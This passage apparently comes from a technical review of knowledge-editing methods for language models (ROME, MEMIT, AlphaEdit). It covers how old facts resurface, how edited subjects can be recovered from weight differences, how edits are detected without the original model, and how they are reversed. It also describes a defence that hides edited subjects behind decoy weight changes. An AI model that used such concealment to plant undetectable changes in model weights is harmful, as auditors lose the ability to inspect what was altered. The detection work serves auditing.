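Attribution gives only weak evidence on this point. Cao and colleagues found that attention and MLP layers lower the old object's score after an edit, but a lower score could reflect either suppression or missing information. Holmov and colleagues point out that MLP layers above the edit contribute similarly to old and new objects, but this does not show that these layers still favour the old one.

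Some prompts do bring the old answer back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and placed one of three kinds of text before the usual prompt. After MEMIT edits that all succeeded on the plain prompt, the model gave the old object in 52.7% of cases when the added text was a Wikipedia summary of that object, 40.2% when it repeated the object, and 37.2% when it was a question about the old fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?".

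These rates do not estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues selected test cases in which the model reverted. All three kinds of text also bring up the old object. An attention head could copy "Biden" from the question even if the model no longer stored any knowledge of the old fact.

To locate the change, they patched states from the run with the added text into a run of the same edited model without it. At the last subject token, states from the earlier layers lowered the probability of the new object. At the final token, states from the later layers made the old object more likely than the new one. Projecting the layers' outputs onto the vocabulary suggested that some late attention layers raised the old object's score, while MLP layers lowered it.

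Even with the added text, the old object ranked below the new one at the subject throughout the earlier layers. The text seems to have weakened the new fact there rather than restored the old one. MEMIT's algebra could explain this, because text before the subject can change the key at the subject's last token and so reduce how strongly the edit responds. Attention in late layers then brought in the old answer at the final token. Two parts of the model contributed to the reversal, and neither has to be a place where MEMIT changed weights.

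### Questions with more than one step

Questions that never mention the old answer give stronger evidence that old facts survive. If an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, the model should also give Hartford as the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso was a citizen. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-Edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, found that edited models usually fail at such questions when the edited fact is the second step, as in this example.

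They first studied how the unedited GPT-J answers two-step questions. At the final token, the unstated subject ("Spain" in this example) was most visible in the residual stream at layers 15 to 17, and the answer at layers 21 to 23. Reducing the signal for the unstated subject at layers 17 to 19 lowered the answer's final probability. One-step questions did not show this sequence, because they name the subject.

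Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model looks up the second fact in MLP layers 17 to 21, but their evidence for those particular layers is weaker. They altered an MLP output to reduce the score of the unstated subject ("Spain"), then read the probability of the answer ("Madrid") from that same altered output. Any drop may only mean that the two words have related directions in the vocabulary, so it does not show that the layer used one to look up the other.

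Zhang and colleagues edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J with PMET, an editor similar to MEMIT. With one edit, the model correctly answered 64.3% of two-step questions when the edited fact was the first step, but only 2.9% when it was the second. With 100 edits, the figures were 63.3% and 3.4%. Before editing, the gap was much smaller, at 50.6% and 41.7%.

Much of this gap arises because the Picasso question does not trigger the edit. The question does not contain the word "Spain", so no token produces the key that the edit needs in layers 3 to 8. "Spain" becomes detectable at the final token only after layer 8, too late to activate the inserted fact, which is still in the weights.

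The old answer must then come from somewhere else. On a larger set of questions of this kind, where the edited fact came last, the PMET-edited model gave the old answer in 41.9% of cases, barely less than the original model's 44.3%. Unlike the prompts of Xie and colleagues, these questions do not supply the old answer. This is good evidence that the edited model can still use the old fact, but it does not show which layers hold it.

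Zhang and colleagues then used two-step prompts to compute a second edit, which they added in later MLP layers. Correct answers to the same questions rose from 6.5% to 33.4%, and old answers fell to 24.3%. Editing later layers can therefore help the model use the new fact to answer more questions. As with one-step edits, this success does not prove that the edited layers held the original fact.

Attribution on the Picasso question might therefore find no trace of an edit that is obvious on the direct question. A fair test would need to use both kinds of prompt and distinguish cases where the edit is never activated from cases where it is activated but attribution misses it.

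The form of the answer also matters. Ye and colleagues asked multi-step questions in a normal chat format and let the models write full replies. An AI judge scored how well each reply used the new fact, from 0 to 100. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.0, Mistral-7B 57.6 and Qwen3.5-9B 60.8, while the unedited models scored between 3 and 7. These questions name the edited subject, so they resemble the easier case in which the edited fact comes first.

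In a sample of correct answers from Qwen3.5-9B after ROME edits, 81.3% worked through the steps in order. Writing out the steps could also help when the edited fact comes second, because once the model has written "Spain", that word can supply the missing key to the edited layers. In GPT-J, however, prompting for step-by-step reasoning only raised accuracy on questions with the edited fact last from 6.5% to 11.9%. When a written step activates the edit, the inserted signal starts at a token in the model's reply, so attribution has to include the reply as well as the question.

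## Finding and removing edits from the weights alone

Tracing and attribution both require running the model, but the weights also contain evidence of edits. Subtracting the original model's weights from the edited model's shows exactly which layers were edited. However, someone who downloads an edited model may not have the original. Even with the original, the inserted facts are hard to separate because the difference at each layer is a single matrix that combines them all.

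### Recovering the edited subjects

A list of candidate subjects makes it possible to split the weight change into separate facts. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, start from an equivalent form of MEMIT's formula:

$$\Delta = R\,(I + K^TC_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^TC_0^{-1}$$

Multiplying by $C_0$ on the right cancels the last factor, so every row of $\Delta C_0$ is a combination of the new facts' keys. A singular value decomposition then gives perpendicular directions, $V$, that span those keys. In a small batch, the number of directions equals the number of edited subjects, because facts about the same subject share a key.

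To check for an edit to Michael Jordan, an investigator runs the original model on a stock sentence containing his name and collects the key $k$ at the lowest edited layer. No edit below that layer has changed its input, so the original model supplies the right key. The score is

$$\rho = \frac{\|V^Tk\|}{\|k\|}$$

which is 1 if the key lies entirely within the span and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

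Sun and colleagues edited batches of 10, 50 and 100 facts and mixed the edited subjects into a list of 2,000 candidates. For MEMIT, the highest-scoring candidates included 93% to 100% of the edited subjects in GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Comparing the output probabilities of the original and edited models worked less well. With 100 CounterFact edits, it found 88% of the subjects in GPT-J, 68% in Llama 3 and 59% in Qwen2.5.

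The relation cannot be recovered from the keys, because MEMIT computes them before the model processes the relation. To find it, Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 candidate prompts through the original and edited models and ranked them by how much the edit had reduced the model's uncertainty. The right prompt came first for about half of the CounterFact edits and was in the top 20 for at least 94%.

Once the subjects are known, the layer shares can also be calculated by multiplying each subject's key at every edited layer by that layer's $\Delta$. An outsider with both models and a good list of names could reconstruct how MEMIT divided the fact across layers without any records from the editor. Sun and colleagues did not calculate the shares, since they wanted to show that edits can leak private data.

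The method should work less well for very large batches. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the weight change has a rank of at most 4,096, so the rank can no longer be used to count the edited subjects. Each key has 16,384 entries, and a random vector would score about 0.5 against a span of 4,096 directions, so edited subjects would be much harder to distinguish from the rest.

An editor can also hide the subjects deliberately. Sun and colleagues' defence replaces $\Delta$ with a matrix that gives the same output for each edited key but whose rows point towards a mixture of real and decoy subjects. For 100 MEMIT edits in Llama 3, this moved the true subjects from an almost perfect average rank of 51 to 394, while the edits remained as successful as before. Because the outputs for the edited keys don't change, two quite different weight changes can produce the same layer shares.

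### Edited layers without the original

Without the original model for comparison, an edit has to be detected from patterns in the edited weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report one such pattern for ROME in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. A ROME update is a rank-one matrix, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of these rows point the same way, which pulls most rows of the edited matrix in one direction. In GPT-2 XL, this raised the average cosine between pairs of rows from 0.00009 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation, which makes the edited layer easy to spot.

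The test fails in Llama 3 even though the update is still there. About half the rows point in each direction, so the update's effects on row similarity cancel out. In the simplified case where every multiple is 1 or −1, the average product of two of them is $(0.8-0.2)^2 = 0.36$ for an 80:20 split, but zero for an even split.

Youssef and colleagues tested row similarity only on ROME edits. A MEMIT batch is probably harder to detect this way, because each row of its weight change combines vectors from many facts and the edit is spread across several layers.

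They also removed between 0 and 15 of the largest components from edited and unedited matrices and counted how many different continuations the model produced for each of 100 Wikipedia passages. In GPT-J, the average was 2.46 for edited weights and 1.37 for unedited ones. In Llama 3, it was 1.84 and 1.36, so this test can detect a difference where row similarity cannot. However, it requires running text through the model, and the edits again came from ROME.

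### Decoding the new object

Youssef and colleagues also tried to read the inserted object from the weights. Their method, EditScope, gives the model the same five made-up tokens every time, so only the edited weights differ between examples. It fine-tunes another part of the model until these tokens produce the inserted object, then tests the result on new edits. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit, they fine-tuned the layer just below the edited range.

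AlphaEdit projects out the directions in which keys from ordinary text vary, so its weight changes should barely respond to such text. The table shows how often EditScope produced the right object.

| Editing method | Model | Familiar relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
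| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The models are unlikely to explain EditScope's failure on AlphaEdit, since it worked well on ROME edits in the same two models. Youssef and colleagues think AlphaEdit overfits less to the new object, which leaves a weaker signal in the weights. AlphaEdit's projection may also remove much of what the edits' triggers have in common. EditScope probably relies on this common part, since it uses one fixed input for all edits.

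The weights still contain information about which subjects were edited. With access to the original model, Sun and colleagues identified at least 93% of the subjects in AlphaEdit batches, about the same as for MEMIT. Without the original model, the edit is much harder to separate from the rest of the weight matrix.

For MEMIT, these results do not show where the fact is stored. EditScope reads all the edited matrices together, and choosing which layer to fine-tune requires already knowing the edited range. Each model also contained only one inserted fact. After a batch of 1,000 edits, the same weights would contain 1,000 objects, and a method that produces one answer could not match each object to its subject.

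### Removing the largest components

Youssef and colleagues also developed a way to reverse edits that requires no training. A singular value decomposition writes the edited matrix $W'$ as a sum of rank-one components, ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

They remove the $k$ largest components and keep the rest, because an edit strong enough to override the old answer should be prominent among the largest ones. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the largest component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update. In Llama 3, no single component exceeded 0.37, so the edit seems to involve several of them.

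For MEMIT, components were removed from all edited layers at once. An edit counted as reversed if the model's next token matched the original model's. The table gives the best result for each setting, with the number of components removed per layer in brackets.

| Model | Single edits | 1,000 facts in one batch | 1,000 facts in ten batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
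| Mistral 7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |

Breaking an edit is easier than restoring the original output. At the best settings for single edits, the new object remained in only about 6% of cases in Qwen2.5 and 2% in Mistral, but the original output returned far less often than the new object disappeared.

Large batches also require removing many more components. The best result for the Qwen2.5 batch came from removing 1,065 of the 3,584 components in each edited matrix, or nearly 30%, which must also remove a great deal unrelated to the inserted facts. AlphaEdit requires removing many components even for single edits. In Llama 3, the best result was 64%, after removing 2,162 of 4,096 components. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's projection, which makes the edits less prominent among the largest components.

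These are best-case figures, because choosing the best $k$ requires knowing the original outputs. A poor choice of $k$ may achieve little. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the top 512 components per layer from GPT-J after 100 MEMIT edits. On paraphrased prompts, agreement with the original model rose only from 35% to 40%.

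A matching next token also does not guarantee that the old fact has returned. In one example from Youssef and colleagues, Mistral originally continued "NRJ Group, that was created in" with "1981". After an edit and its removal, the model answered "1999". This would probably still count as a successful reversal, because Mistral writes numbers digit by digit and both years start with "1".

### One mask for a thousand facts

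Holmov and colleagues trained a mask that reverses MEMIT edits by changing a much smaller part of the model. It sets selected entries of the last edited layer's matrix to zero. Training rewarded the mask for making the old object more likely than the new one and for keeping the model's outputs close to the original's, and penalised it for zeroing more than 10% of the entries.

They trained the mask on one model with 1,000 inserted facts, then applied it unchanged to another model with 1,000 different facts. The table shows how often the old object became more likely than the new one.

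| Model | Entries set to zero | Training facts | Unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

Before masking, the GPT-2 XL model preferred the old object in only 7.2% of cases. The mask could not have learned the old answers to the unseen questions, so they must have come from the rest of the model. This agrees with the evidence from two-step questions that old facts can survive an edit, but again it does not show which layers hold them.

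Holmov and colleagues conclude that different edits rely on the same small subset of weights. However, the mask removes parts of the original matrix as well as parts of the edit. Let $M$ be 1 where the mask sets an entry to zero and 0 elsewhere, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication entry by entry. The layer's output for a key $k$ is then

$$(W+\Delta)k - (W\odot M)k - (\Delta\odot M)k$$

The last term removes part of the edit. The middle term removes part of the original matrix, the same part in every edited model. A mask could therefore work on unseen edits by weakening a process the model uses to recall all facts, even if the edits' weight changes have nothing in common.

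Several of their results suggest this. In GPT-2 XL, the size of the ROME update was 18.47 over the whole matrix and 1.85 over the masked entries. If these figures are norms, as their size suggests, the masked tenth of the matrix contained only about 1% of the update's squared norm. In a separate test, they selected the largest entries of the edited matrix instead of training a mask. Setting those entries to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values, but zeroing removes original weights as well as the edit.

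The side effects are also consistent with this. In Llama 3.2, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.46 to 10.78 after MEMIT, then to 12.53 after masking. If the mask had simply removed the edits, perplexity should have fallen back towards 9.46. It did fall with ROME in GPT-2 XL, from 44.5 to 25.7, though the original model's perplexity was 17.8.

Restoring the original values at the masked positions would be a cleaner test. If most edits still failed, that would mean they need the weight changes at those positions. If the edits survived, that would mean the mask works mainly by removing original weights.

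### What breaking one layer shows

The mask changes only one of the five layers that MEMIT edited in GPT-2 XL. The facts may still have been stored across several layers, because an edit can fail when it loses one of several necessary parts. In the earlier toy model of Llama-3-8B, removing the last layer's weight change took away most of the new answer's probability, although the other four layers still contributed their shares of the edit. Masking the last layer might therefore reverse most edits while leaving nearly half of the inserted change in place.

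A shared mask is also a poor way to find where a single fact is stored, because it removes the same entries whether the edit concerns Michael Jordan's sport or the location of the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, the ROME mask was concentrated in a few of the matrix's 1,600 output dimensions. It removed almost three quarters of the weights for one dimension but less than a tenth for most others. These few dimensions may be parts of the residual stream that many factual answers need.

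Holmov and colleagues also tested whether the mask could block new edits. When they kept it active during ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They take this to mean that the masked weights are necessary for an edit and that ROME has no other way to make one.

ROME calculates its weight change without accounting for the mask, assuming that every entry of the matrix will contribute to the output. If the mask then sets some entries to zero, the layer no longer returns the value that ROME calculated. An editor that accounted for the mask might find a different weight change that worked. Comparing the result with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the particular entries masked. The experiment is also weak evidence about MEMIT, which could compensate for a masked layer by writing more in later ones.

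### Reversing some edits and keeping others

If each fact occupied its own part of the weights, reversing one edit should be possible without disturbing the rest. Jiang and colleagues tried this with a list of the facts to reverse but without the original model. They assigned an adjustable factor between 0 and 1 to each entry of the top singular vectors. They trained these factors so that, for the selected facts, the model's outputs roughly matched those it produces with all the top components removed. A penalty discouraged changes at tokens other than the last subject token.

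They inserted 100 CounterFact facts into each model and tried to reverse 50 of them. In the table, "reversed" means the next token for one of those 50 matched the original model's, and "kept" means the next token for one of the other facts still matched the edited model's.

| Model | ROME, reversed | ROME, kept | MEMIT, reversed | MEMIT, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 74% | 82% | 84% |
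| Mistral 7B | 84% | 90% | 62% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 84% | 59% | 55% |

The figures for reversed facts include some facts that needed no reversal. On the test's paraphrased prompts, the MEMIT-edited GPT-2 XL matched the original model's output in 47% of cases before reversal, compared with 24% for Mistral and 21% for Llama 3.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT edits are harder to reverse because MEMIT spreads them over several layers. They take the partial success as evidence that each edit occupies a small set of entries among the top components, and that these sets overlap little when the number of edits is moderate.

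A simpler method casts doubt on this interpretation. Jiang and colleagues also used AlphaEdit to edit the selected facts back towards their old answers, without looking for where the first edits were stored. For MEMIT edits in Llama 3, both methods reversed 59% of the selected facts, but editing back kept 77% of the other edits, compared with 55% for the adjustable factors. The factors did better on some other tests. For example, with zsRE facts in Mistral, they kept 85% of the other edits, compared with 56% for editing back. Since editing back can also be selective, selective reversal alone does not show that a method has found where each fact is stored.

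Each fact's term in MEMIT's formula normally changes nearly the whole matrix, so the formula also gives no reason to expect a small set of entries for each fact. Suppressing a few entries may break the edit while leaving most of its changes to the weights in place.

The adjustable factors would not show how much of a fact each layer holds either. For MEMIT, Jiang and colleagues adjust the highest edited layer first and then work downwards. If adjusting that layer already reverses a fact, the lower layers need little further change, even if they hold much of the fact.
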